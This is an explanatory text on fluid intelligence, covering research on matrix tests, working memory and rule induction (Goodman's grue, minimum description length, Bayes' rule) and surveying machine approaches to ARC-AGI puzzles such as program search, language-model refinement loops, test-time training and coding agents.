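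Thomas Redick and colleagues ran a better-controlled study in 2013. One group did 20 sessions of dual n-back, another did 20 sessions of a visual search task that also got harder as they improved, and a third did no training. Everyone took several tests of fluid intelligence before, during and after the training period. Both trained groups became much better at their own task, but neither improved more than the untrained group on any of the intelligence tests.

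Early meta-analyses disagreed about whether working-memory training raises fluid intelligence. Jacky Au and colleagues combined 20 n-back studies in 2015 and found a gain of 0.24 standard deviations, or 3 to 4 IQ points. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme analyzed 87 publications on working-memory training in general. People improved on other working-memory tasks, but studies whose control group also did some kind of training showed no convincing gain in nonverbal reasoning. The second result deserves more weight because, with an untrained control group, researchers can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of expecting it to work.

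This doesn't show that working memory is irrelevant to reasoning, because people can get better at n-back by learning tricks for that task, such as rehearsing the letters in groups, without increasing their working memory capacity.

### A problem is new only to someone

How novel a matrix problem is depends on who is solving it, though psychologists often describe such problems as novel. Fox and Mitchum give the example of a matrix whose rows contain different three-sided shapes. Most readers see triangles at once because they learned the category as children. Someone without that category would have to discover that the shapes have the same number of sides to reach the same answer.

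Practice has the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose two job applicants each solve 28 of the 36 Advanced problems. One has never seen a matrix problem, while the other has spent a month with a practice book and knows all of the roughly five common types of rule. The score is better evidence of fluid ability in the first applicant than in the second, whose result partly reflects what Hebb called a store of solutions. To tell the difference, the examiner needs to know something about the applicants' histories. An examiner testing a language model likewise needs to know something about its training data, which may have included the test.

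For people with similar histories, the scores are much more informative. Raven reports that problems that were hard for British children from one social class in 1979 were also hard for those from the others. The correlations between the problems' difficulties in eight classes ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. Among four ethnic groups in one American school district, the correlations were at least 0.98. In another district, matrix scores predicted school achievement about equally well for Hispanic and other white children. Raven concludes that the test measures the same thing in each group, and that nobody can dismiss the differences between groups as meaningless.

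The first conclusion is well supported, at least for the groups Raven compares. But these correlations can't show that a difference in average scores reflects a difference in ability. If unfamiliarity with such puzzles cut the success rates on three problems from 80%, 60% and 40% to 60%, 40% and 20%, the correlation would still be 1. Similarly, in Britain the statistical behavior of the problems hardly changed between 1938 and 1979, although scores rose a great deal. Children in Brazil, Turkey and Malaysia scored below British children of 1979 but mostly above those of 1938, so, as Raven recognizes, whatever raised British scores in those forty years could also explain the gaps between countries.

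## Why is discovering rules treated as the core of fluid intelligence?

The idea is older than the term "fluid intelligence". In 1923, Charles Spearman argued that people get from what they perceive to something new by two operations, which he called the eduction of relations and the eduction of correlates ("eduction" comes from the Latin for drawing out). In the eduction of relations, a person sees how two things are related, for example that *hot* and *cold* are opposites. In the eduction of correlates, a person starts with one thing and a relation and arrives at another thing, so *tall* and "opposite" lead to *short*.

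An analogy requires both operations, which match two of Sternberg's steps, inference and application. Spearman thought the tests that required the most eduction were the best measures of g, and his student Raven designed the matrices to require it. Cattell defined fluid ability as the power to perceive relations between "fundaments", a term he took from Spearman.

### The narrow abilities within Gf

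The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) scheme lists three narrow abilities under fluid intelligence (Gf). *Intelligence across humans and machines* names them as induction, general sequential reasoning and quantitative reasoning. General sequential reasoning is mostly what other people call deduction.

| Narrow ability | What the test-taker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Finds the rule behind the material | Which group doesn't belong: ABCD, MNOP, RSTV or FGHI? (RSTV, because it skips a letter) |
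| General sequential reasoning | Draws a conclusion from stated premises | Ann is taller than Bea, and Bea is taller than Cam. Who is shortest? (Cam) |
| Quantitative reasoning | Does either of these with numbers | 3, 6, 5, 10, 9, 18, ? (17, because the steps are "double" and "subtract one") |

Induction is the strongest candidate for the core of Gf partly because so many of the standard tests require it. Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell (2017), in *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*, quote John Carroll's definition of induction, in which the test-taker must "discover the rules that govern the materials" and then demonstrate that discovery in some way. Carroll's list of the most characteristic induction tests includes matrices, series and classification, which are also three of the four subtests in Cattell's Culture Fair test.

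These tests also have high loadings. In *Graph Mapping* (2022), Jastrzębski, Ociepka and Chuderski calculated a fluid reasoning factor on which Raven's Advanced matrices loaded 0.90, figure analogies 0.86 and Cattell's test 0.85. These loadings are inflated because the factor came from only these three tests, so each test was partly compared with itself. In Kvist and Gustafsson's larger battery, Raven's had a much lower loading on Gf, though two number series still loaded highly. Single problems can also have high loadings. *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information* reports that 15 number-series problems attempted by 909 people loaded between 0.52 and 0.87 on one reasoning factor, with an average of 0.69.

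But a loading describes a whole test, and solving a matrix involves more than discovering the rules. People also have to match the parts of the figures, remember the rules and apply them. Any of these steps could be why matrix tests measure Gf well.

### Working memory as the rival explanation

The main rival view is that tests of fluid intelligence mostly measure working memory. Psychologists usually measure working memory with tasks that require people to remember some things while working on others. In one task, people see a series of equations such as 3 + 4 = 8, judge whether each is correct, and afterwards recall all the stated answers in order.

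In 1990, Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between working memory and reasoning in four samples, and asked in their title whether reasoning ability is "(little more than)" working-memory capacity. Later estimates vary a good deal. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, review several of them:

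| Analysis | Correlation with working memory |
|---|---|
| Kyllonen and Christal's four samples | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| A later study with Raven's matrices and Cattell's test | 0.59 |
| Average of 86 samples, for intelligence in general | 0.48 |
| Average of 14 datasets, for Gf in particular | 0.72 |
| A reanalysis that corrected some problems of method | 0.85 |

A correlation of 0.72 means that the two abilities share about 52% of their variation, and one of 0.85 means about 72%. Both correlations are strong, but neither means that the two abilities are the same.

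Some of the highest correlations between working memory and reasoning are probably too high. Kyllonen and Christal used arithmetic problems to measure both, so people who were good at arithmetic did better on both. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* (Chuderski, 2022) describes a study in which a correlation of 0.94 fell to 0.74 once the researchers controlled for motivation, anxiety, openness to experience and age. Time limits have an even larger effect. In another study that Chuderski cites, working memory shared 100% of its variation with two intelligence tests under a strict time limit, but only 36% when people had almost unlimited time. Under time pressure, few people reach the hardest problems, which need the most reasoning.

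These correlations can't show that working memory *causes* high scores, so Hagemann and colleagues interfered with it directly. They randomly assigned 60 students to four groups, who worked on 18 of Raven's Advanced problems while a metronome played. The first group had to say a random digit at every beat, which takes constant attention. The second repeated "one, two, three, four", the third pressed four keys in a fixed order, and the fourth ignored the beat.

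Only the random digits lowered scores, and they explained 15% of the variation. When 60 other students did the same side tasks during three working-memory tests, the side tasks explained 32%, 36% and 48% of the variation in scores. Hagemann and colleagues conclude that working memory affects fluid reasoning, but that many other factors do too.

Those figures somewhat overstate the contrast, because the 15% is the effect of the random digits alone, while the others also include the effects of counting and key-pressing, which clearly disrupted two of the memory tests. The fairest comparison is with the one memory test that counting and key-pressing did not significantly affect, where the random digits explained 30% of the variation. That is about twice as much as in matrix reasoning, which still counts against treating working memory and matrix reasoning as a single ability.

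Researchers also disagree about which part of working memory matters. *Beyond Working Memory Capacity* argues that attention control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and ignore distractions, matters more than how much a person can store. Domnick, Zimmer and colleagues (2017), in *Is the Correlation between Storage Capacity and Matrix Reasoning Driven by the…*, tested whether storage capacity is linked to matrix reasoning because people have to store partial answers. They gave 84 students matrices in which the answer had three parts, each with its own rule. In one version students could enter each part as soon as they found it, and in the other they had to remember the whole answer until the matrix disappeared. If storing partial answers were the link, storage capacity should have mattered more in the second version. Storage capacity and matrix performance were about equally correlated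 in both, although a study this small would miss a modest difference.

Many earlier studies checked whether working memory matters more on problems that require people to remember more. Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021), in *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands cannot be used to test…*, simulated three models in which limited capacity caused differences in performance. They found that almost any pattern of correlations could result, so this comparison cannot show whether working memory is the cause.

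### What happens when people already know the rules

If matrix tests measure Gf well because people must discover the rules, telling people the rules in advance should make the tests worse measures. But in 2015 experiments by Loesche, Wiley and Hasselhorn, coaching people in the rules did not weaken the correlation between their test scores and working memory, which served as the measure of general ability. Chuderski adds that the coached people were more likely to build the answer and less likely to eliminate options. Knowing the rules also improves people's scores. Julie Levacher and colleagues compared people with and without this knowledge in 2022 and concluded in their paper's title that people can "play the game without knowing the rules" but are better off knowing them.

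However, the 2015 result doesn't settle whether discovery belongs to Gf. If Gf consists of both discovering rules and holding information, removing the discovery would leave a purer test of holding information, and the test's correlation with working memory would rise, as it did in two of the three experiments. To find out whether the test had become a worse measure of Gf, the researchers would have needed to compare it with something other than working memory.

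A study by Berit Carlstedt, Jan-Eric Gustafsson and Eva Ullstadius (2000) comes closer to doing this. They gave people three fluid tests, either one after another or with the problems mixed together. The mixed order should demand more discovery, because the kind of rule keeps changing. Yet the problems had higher loadings on g when the tests came one after another. Chuderski considers this convincing evidence that rule discovery contributes little. But people still have to discover rules when similar problems come in a row, and those who find a rule early have an advantage because they can reuse it. The higher loadings may therefore partly reflect how quickly people learn rules.

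Kyllonen and colleagues describe related evidence from a task in which people control a small simulated system by changing some quantities and watching how others respond. Fluid ability predicted performance well when the researchers explained how the quantities were connected, but poorly when people had to work out the connections themselves. One explanation is that discovery by experiment also depends on factors such as persistence and motivation. This kind of discovery resembles scientific research more than a matrix test does, because people must decide which examples to look at.

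Chuderski goes further and argues that a test of Gf needs hardly any reasoning. In a series of experiments, people saw pairs such as A > B, C < B and C > D. When they had to combine the pairs to work out the order of A and D, their accuracy correlated 0.55 with Gf. The correlation was 0.58 when they only had to recognize a pair they had just seen, and 0.46 when they had to tell A/B from A\B. It disappeared only when they compared pairs of letters with no sign between them. In *Graph Mapping*, people match points in two networks that have the same connections but look different, so they know from the start what relation to look for. Their scores correlated 0.61 on average with the three reasoning tests, but only 0.41 with the working-memory tasks.

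Chuderski argues that Gf depends on keeping each element firmly tied to its role in a relation. In "Tom gave Ann a cat", for example, Tom is the giver and Ann is the receiver. Someone who loses track of these roles can't use a rule, whether they discovered it or a teacher told them.

These results are good evidence that people's scores on fluid tests can differ for reasons that have little to do with discovery, but weaker evidence about what fluid intelligence is. A trait can help predict performance without being part of the ability itself, as resting pulse may help predict how fast a person runs a mile. The people in these studies also already knew most of the kinds of rule that matrix tests use, as Carpenter and colleagues' students did. Weber, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions*, note that almost everyone solves matrix problems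 that have only one rule. An ability that nearly everyone has to the required degree can't explain why some people score higher than others, even if every problem requires it.

Weber and colleagues also give an idea of how many correct rules the usual scoring leaves out. Their 198 students built their answers to 18 problems piece by piece, so the researchers could score each rule separately. The students got about 30 of the 48 rules right, or 63%, but solved only 38% of the problems, because one missing rule makes the whole answer wrong.

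So there is good reason to think that the task in these tests is discovering rules, but much weaker reason to think that rule discovery mainly explains why one student scores higher than another. The two claims are easy to confuse because the word "core" is used for both.

### What tests with figures leave out

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) accept that matrix tests measure rule discovery, but object that these tests measure too little of reasoning. Their paper, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, presents a test of formal proofs for language models. They argue that tests with figures measure only the inductive part of Gf and leave out deduction, which is essential to mathematics. They quote an earlier review's advice that a good reasoning test should probably cover all three narrow abilities, or at least not lean heavily towards one.

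Arkoudas and Batzoglou also distinguish two kinds of abstraction. Perceptual abstraction lets people recognize that two shapes are both triangles despite differences in size or angle. Conceptual abstraction groups things by properties people can't see, as when someone recognizes that a thermometer, a clock and a yardstick are all measuring instruments. They place matrix tests between the two, but much closer to the perceptual kind. Matrix tests don't test the concepts science depends on, such as natural selection and acceleration, which people form and explain with the help of language.

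This objection can be partly answered. Chuderski reports that inductive and deductive factors typically correlate almost perfectly, so a good inductive test ranks people in nearly the same order as a deductive one. Matrix problems also require some deduction, because the solver must work out what the rules imply for the missing figure. The harder problems require much more than recognizing shapes. In some, people have to match a line with an empty space, or group a curve with a rectangle because both are horizontal.

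The point about concepts is harder to answer. A test about natural selection would favor people who had studied biology, so it would measure crystallized intelligence (Gc) along with Gf. Test designers use figures to avoid this, but this leaves out the kind of abstraction that Arkoudas and Batzoglou care about most. Deduction is easier to cover. *FLUX (Fluid Intelligence Luxembourg)* describes a test for children from many language backgrounds that includes material meant to require deduction as well as induction. The near-perfect correlation was also found in people, so a machine that is good at one kind of reasoning may not be good at the other.

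### Why examples never settle the rule

Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, although the whole debate so far rests on the assumption that a problem has only one to discover. After 1, 2, 4, the next number is 8 if each number doubles the last, 7 if the steps grow by one, and 1 if the series repeats.

It is easy to prove that *any* number could come next. Let n be the position in the series, and consider the formula

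2ⁿ⁻¹ + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3).

In each of the first three positions, one of the brackets is zero, so the formula gives 1, 2 and 4 whatever c is. In the fourth position it gives 8 + 6c. Setting c to 0 gives 8, setting it to 2 gives 20, and a suitable c will give 100 or any other number.

More examples rule out some of these formulas but always leave infinitely many others. The same problem arises with formulas that aren't contrived. If you join every pair of points on a circle with a straight line, the circle has at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one, two, three, four and five points respectively. Six points give at most 31 regions, not the 32 that almost anyone would expect.

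The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the same problem affects ordinary beliefs about the world. He invented the word "grue", whose definition depends on a chosen future date. A thing is grue if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. So the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the second rule implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

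Whether "green" or "grue" looks simpler depends on the language one starts with. To an English speaker, "grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman pointed out that the reverse is true for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", his word for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. That person would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman's own solution was that people rightly prefer words like "green" because they have long used them in successful predictions.

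A solver therefore needs some preference among rules before seeing any examples. Two closely related methods make such preferences exact.

### Choosing the shortest description

The principle of minimum description length, which the Finnish information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, treats a rule as a way to save space. The best rule H for some data D is the one that minimizes

L(H) + L(D | H),

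where L(H) is the length of the rule and L(D | H) is the length of the data for someone who already has the rule. A rule that is too simple leaves a lot of the data still to describe. One that is too complicated takes up more space than it saves.

Length is measured in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one number from 1 to 100 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so listing the seven numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 takes about 47. If the rule "start at 1 and keep doubling" takes 20 bits in some language, and we already know how many numbers are in the series, the rule describes the whole series and saves about 27 bits. But listing only 1, 2 and 4 also takes about 20 bits, so the rule saves nothing there. This fits the intuition that three examples are not much evidence for a rule.

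The same calculation shows when to tolerate an exception. If the sixth number is 33 instead of 32, the doubling rule needs a correction that gives the position (2.8 bits, for one of seven) and the actual number (6.6 bits). This brings the total to about 29 bits, still far below 47. A solver should therefore keep the rule and treat 33 as an error, unless another rule of less than 29 bits produces the whole series exactly.

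The figure of 20 bits was invented, and a rule's actual length depends on the language it is written in, which is Goodman's problem again. In a language with a short word for doubling, the doubling rule is short. In a language that only has words for adding, "the steps grow by one" might be shorter, and the best continuation of 1, 2, 4 would change from 8 to 7. Mathematicians have shown that the choice between general-purpose programming languages matters less as the data grow. A program in one language can always run in another with the help of a translator, so the shortest descriptions differ by at most the translator's length. But a typical reasoning problem has only two or three examples, so that difference can decide the answer.

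### Weighing rules with Bayes' rule

The other method uses probabilities. Bayes' rule says that the probability of a rule given the data is proportional to its prior probability (how likely it was before the data) times its likelihood (how probable the data would be if the rule were true):

P(H | D) ∝ P(H) × P(D | H).

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum used this to explain how people generalize in what he called the number game. An experimenter thinks of a rule that picks out some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and gives a few random examples that fit it. The player then judges which other numbers fit. If the examples are 2, 8, 16 and 64, most people think of powers of two and expect 32 to fit but not 10. But the rule "even numbers" also fits all four examples.

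If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a remarkable coincidence for all four examples to be powers of two. The range contains seven powers of two, counting 1, and fifty even numbers. If the experimenter draws each example at random from the numbers that fit the rule, and may draw the same one twice, any particular example has a probability of 1/7 under "powers of two" and 1/50 under "even numbers". For four examples, the likelihoods are (1/7)⁴ and (1/50)⁴, so the examples are (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600, times as probable under "powers of two".

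This is before taking the priors into account. Suppose a player initially thinks "even numbers" is ten times as likely, because it is a more common idea. The odds then develop like this:

| Number of examples | Odds for powers of two from the examples alone | Odds after including the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 51 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 364 to 1 | 36 to 1 |
| 4 | 2,603 to 1 | 260 to 1 |

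After one example the player should still slightly favor even numbers, but the second is enough to change that.

The likelihood alone would mislead the player, however, because it always favors the rule that fits the examples and picks out the fewest numbers. "Powers of two except 32" covers six numbers instead of seven, so its likelihood is (7/6)⁴, or about 1.9, times that of "powers of two". For "only 2, 8, 16 and 64", the ratio is (7/4)⁴, or about 9. Nobody takes these rules seriously, but the only reason to reject them is the prior, which makes such arbitrary rules much less probable from the start.

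Minimum description length leads to the same choice as Bayes' rule if each rule's prior matches its description length. The most efficient code for an event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the four examples take about 11.2 bits to describe if the rule is "powers of two" and 22.6 bits if it is "even numbers". The difference of 11.3 bits corresponds to odds of 2,600 to 1. "Even numbers" would therefore be chosen only if it were more than 11.3 bits shorter to state, which is equivalent to having a prior more than 2,600 times as high in Bayes' rule.

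The calculation also assumes that the examples are random. If the experimenter had first picked four numbers without looking at the rule and then reported that they all fit, that report would be certain under either rule, so the examples would favor neither. Test writers also depart from this assumption by choosing examples that point to one rule, and a good solver takes advantage of this.

As Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out, once the priors and likelihoods are fixed, the rest of the calculation is deduction. But Bayes' rule doesn't determine which prior to adopt. The inductive part of discovering rules, which distinguishes it from arithmetic, lies largely in choosing the priors and thinking of the right rule in the first place. BETTERAVEN's programmers supplied most of this by giving it a list of rule types.

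The right answer to a reasoning problem is therefore the one that people with similar priors agree on. If a test asks what follows 1, 2, 4 and offers 5, 6, 8 and 9, most people will choose 8. If 7 is also an option, the problem is ambiguous, and a careful designer will add another number to the series or remove one of the options. This works well as long as the designer and the test-takers find the same rules natural. A person with a different upbringing, or a machine, may not share those preferences, and may find a rule that fits every example but still get no points.

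## How do machines discover rules from a few examples?

A machine that discovers rules needs a way to generate candidate rules and a way to choose among those that fit the examples, since examples alone never determine the rule. Researchers have approached both tasks in very different ways, and in recent years they have mostly compared the results on one kind of puzzle.

The puzzle comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI), which the software engineer François Chollet published in 2019. Each task contains a few pairs of colored grids, usually about three, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver gets a new input grid and has to produce its output, with no options to choose from. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colors for each cell (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*,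 2026). The solver has two attempts at each new input, and an answer with one wrong cell earns nothing. Every task has its own rule, but the rules assume only ideas that children normally have by the age of four, such as objects and simple counting.

The following invented task is much smaller than a real one. In it, 0 stands for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red:

| Row | Example 1 input | Example 1 output | Example 2 input | Example 2 output | New input |
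|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 0 0 | 0 0 2 | 1 1 0 | 0 2 2 | 0 0 0 |
| Middle | 1 1 0 | 0 2 2 | 0 1 0 | 0 2 0 | 1 0 0 |
| Bottom | 1 0 0 | 0 0 2 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 |

The shape flips from left to right, and blue becomes red, so the answer is 0 0 0 in the top row, 0 0 2 in the middle and 0 2 2 at the bottom. Example 1 alone would not have been enough to find this rule, because its shape looks the same upside down and a half turn therefore has the same effect as a flip. Example 2 rules out the half turn.

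### Early programs

In the early 1960s Thomas Evans, a student at MIT, wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric analogies ("A is to B as C is to what?"). It took descriptions of line drawings, split them into parts, and listed relations such as "inside" and "above". It then looked for rules that changed A into B, and loosened them until they also changed C into one of the answer figures. Evans had the program choose the answer whose rule needed the least loosening, which built in a preference for the most specific rule that still worked.

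Copycat, a computer program that Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed in the 1980s, solved analogies between strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people say *ijl*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but the rule "replace the last letter with d" fits the example just as well and gives *ijd*. Copycat built a description of the strings through many small, partly random steps. The steps became less random as the description became more coherent, and different runs could end with different answers.

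A harder case for Copycat is *xyz*, because no letter follows *z*. On some runs the program answered *wyz*. This required detecting that *abc* starts at one end of the alphabet and *xyz* stops at the other, then replacing "last" with "first" and "next" with "previous". FAIRAVEN, the simulation of a median student solving Raven's problems, could not revise its first interpretation of a problem like this. But Copycat had only the alphabet and a small set of concepts that its designers had chosen.

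From 2018, researchers tried to avoid hand-built concepts by training neural networks on large numbers of computer-generated matrix problems. Some of these networks scored well because of a flaw in the problems. In RAVEN, a popular collection, a network could usually find the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the matrix, as with the "three squares" matrix worked earlier. Later collections balanced the options to fix this, and ARC avoids the problem because it has no options.

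### Searching through programs

In program search, a designer writes a set of basic operations on grids, and a computer tries combinations of them until it finds a short program that turns every example input into its output. The computer then runs that program on the new input.

Suppose the designer supplies ten operations, including flips, turns and changes of color. None of the ten one-step programs solves the invented task, because the shape both moves and changes color. The search then tries the 100 two-step programs. One of them, "half turn, then blue to red", works for example 1 but not for example 2. "Flip left to right, then blue to red" works for both, and so does the same pair of steps in reverse order.

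However, the search takes much longer with each added step. With 100 operations there are 100 million four-step programs, which a computer checking a million a second could test in under two minutes. Five-step programs would take nearly three hours, and six-step programs almost twelve days. If the rule needs an operation that the designer left out, the search will never find it.

Even so, short programs can solve a good part of the original test. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), basic brute-force search could have reached 49% on it as early as 2020. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a harder second version, with tasks written to resist such methods. Most of these tasks combine two or more rules, so if each of two rules takes three steps, the search has to cover six steps.

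A computer can search fewer programs by evolving them. It keeps the programs that come closest to the right outputs, changes or combines them at random, and repeats. In the invented task, a program that does nothing gets 7 of the 18 output cells right. Changing blue to red gets 10 right, flipping gets 11, and doing both gets all 18. Because each correct step gets more cells right, evolution can find the steps one at a time.

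But a correct first step doesn't always make the output look better, especially if a second step depends on it. This may be partly why an evolutionary system described in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, with up to 64 minutes for each, but did much worse on new tasks in ARC-AGI-2. The paper attributes the drop to the new tasks combining more operations and using more elaborate abstractions, and concludes that simply allowing more combinations is not the solution.

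### Language models that write and revise programs

Another way to reduce the search is to have a language model propose programs that are likely to work. Because the model has learned from a great deal of code and explanation, it rarely tries arbitrary combinations. It can also write in an ordinary programming language such as Python, so it is not limited to a designer's list of operations.

The usual method has four steps:

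1. The example grids go into the model's input as rows of numbers, with a request for a program.
2. The computer runs the model's program on the example inputs.
3. It compares the results with the example outputs.
4. If they differ, the model receives the errors and writes a new version.

Chollet and his colleagues call this a refinement loop. In the invented task, a model might write a program for a half turn, based mainly on example 1. In example 2, that program would put the shape at the bottom instead of the top, getting four cells wrong. This error is a strong hint, so the model would probably try a left-right flip next.

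The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from the company Poetiq that has a language model write code, runs and checks the code, fixes errors, and combines several independent runs. ARC Prize (2025), the organization behind the test, verified that the system raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the gain came entirely from the loop around the model. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31.

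Symbolica (2026), a company that builds agents that run code, compared its agents with the same models using written reasoning alone. On the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the agents raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 28% to 50%, GPT-5.2's from 60% to 70%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 79% to 85%. The weaker models gained more points because they had more errors to remove. The agents removed a similar share of each model's errors, about 30% for Opus 4.5, 26% for GPT-5.2 and 30% for Opus 4.6.

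Some rules are easier to state in words than in code. Jeremy Berman, an independent programmer, had models evolve candidate rules in Python and later switched to plain English, as he describes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. "Complete the pattern hidden behind the square" takes one short sentence in English but a long program in Python. However, a computer can't run English, so a language model has to follow the instructions, and it may make mistakes even if the rule is right.

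A program can also pass the examples without being right. It could store the two example outputs and return the matching one, which would pass every check but be useless for the new input. The system in Land (2026), *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, therefore has models judge the reasoning behind the candidates. It solved 72.9% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at $38.99 per task. Other systems take a vote among independent runs, which works if wrong programs disagree with each other more than right ones do.

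### Answering without a program

A language model can also produce the output grid directly from the examples and the new input, without writing a program. This is in-context learning, in which the model uses examples in its input to do a new task without changing its weights.

Models did poorly on ARC when they had to write the grid immediately. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of thought before answering, do much better. In that text, a model can propose a half turn, find that it fails on example 2, and try a flip, so the refinement loop happens within the model's own writing. Long reasoning isn't always necessary, though. Chollet and colleagues compare two versions of Gemini 3 on a single task, where one used 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other used 138,000.

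Without a program, though, a model has to apply the rule afresh to every new grid. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested how consistently models do this by giving them ten new inputs for each task instead of the usual one or two. The best model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. This is a severe standard, because even a model that knew every rule and applied it correctly 87% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right on only about 25% of tasks. The result is therefore good evidence that the models are inconsistent, but weaker evidence that they fail to find the rules.

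### Training on the examples of the puzzle

Test-time training changes a model's weights during the test. It trains the model on the examples from one puzzle, uses it to answer that puzzle, and usually restores the earlier weights before the next one.

Two or three examples are very little to train on, so the software makes more. It can show the model example 1 and the input of example 2, and train it to predict the output of example 2. It can also turn or flip all the grids of a task and swap the colors. The invented task has 8 orientations and 72 ways to replace blue and red with two different colors, which makes 576 versions. The rule changes with the grids. After a quarter turn, for example, the shapes flip from top to bottom instead of left to right. The model answers several versions, and the software reverses the changes in each answer and keeps the answers that occur most often.

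The best-known example is NVARC, which won the 2025 ARC Prize competition by scoring 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $0.20 per task. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, who created NVARC, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights, according to their employer, NVIDIA. ARC Prize says the entry combines a test-time-trained model, parts based on a much smaller network, and a large amount of synthetic data.

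It is hard to say how much of the score came from the test-time training. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, point out that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples. Such a model has already been trained on many similar puzzles before it is given a new one, like the job applicant who practiced with a book of matrix problems.

### Small networks trained only on puzzles

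Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million weights and was not trained on ordinary text. It works with the question, its current answer, and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. The network updates the notes several times, uses them to update the answer, and repeats this process up to 16 times. In the invented task, an early answer might have the shape in the right place but the wrong color, and a later one might correct the color. The model outputs a finished grid, not a readable rule.

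The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Mithil Vakde got similar scores, 44% and 7%, with a small network of a more common type (Vakde, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). He trained it from scratch in an hour and a half on the training puzzles and the examples from the evaluation puzzles, without the hidden answers. Each puzzle had its own learned label, so the network could use what the puzzles have in common while keeping their rules separate.

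Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. A small network can therefore learn these concepts from other puzzles and needs only a few examples to work out how a new puzzle uses them. Larger versions of this approach have since performed better. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

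### Finding the shortest description

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses only the puzzle it is solving. It starts with a random network of 76,000 weights and trains it on that puzzle for about 20 minutes, following the principle of minimum description length.

The invented task shows why this can work. Listing one cell takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so listing the 18 cells of the two example outputs takes about 60 bits. A rule that produces both outputs is shorter than the list if it takes fewer than 60 bits to state. A half turn would need corrections for four cells. Each correction takes about 7.5 bits, 4.2 for the position and 3.3 for the color, so the four add about 30 bits. If the flip and the half turn are about equally long to state, the description using the flip is about 30 bits shorter.

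CompressARC makes many small adjustments to the network's numbers, each in a direction that reduces the estimated length of the total description, instead of listing rules and counting their bits. The data doesn't include the missing output, so the network fills it in with whatever follows from the description it has found. The method solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

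AlexNot applies the same principle to programs that people can read, and it has no neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe an evolutionary search for the programs that compress a task best, guided by hand-written detectors for simple patterns. The search keeps many candidate programs, weighted roughly by their probability, instead of a single best one.

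AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks (13.33%). That is far below the best systems, but each task took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035, less than a five-thousandth of NVARC's cost. Combining the two systems gave 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, about 7.5 points more than NVARC's winning score, so AlexNot must have solved some tasks that NVARC could not.

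### Coding agents

The strongest open systems of 2026 combine several of these methods in coding agents, which are language models that can write files, run programs and decide what to do next. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built one set of agents for ARC-AGI-2 and another for ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the test, which consists of interactive games. Both sets of agents run without internet access and use an openly available model with 176 billion weights, about 25,000 times as many as the Tiny Recursive Model.

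One refinement loop for ARC-AGI-2 has several agents work on a task separately. Each writes programs and tests them on the examples, and then another agent inspects their solutions and revises the proposed outputs. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard.

ARC-AGI-3 games come with no examples or instructions, so an agent has to gather its own evidence by acting. Frieder's agents make a few moves to test an idea about the rules, then record in files which rules they have confirmed, which ideas they have ruled out, and which scripts they may need again. The model's weights don't change during a game, so everything an agent learns about the game is in those files or in the model's current input. These agents scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard.

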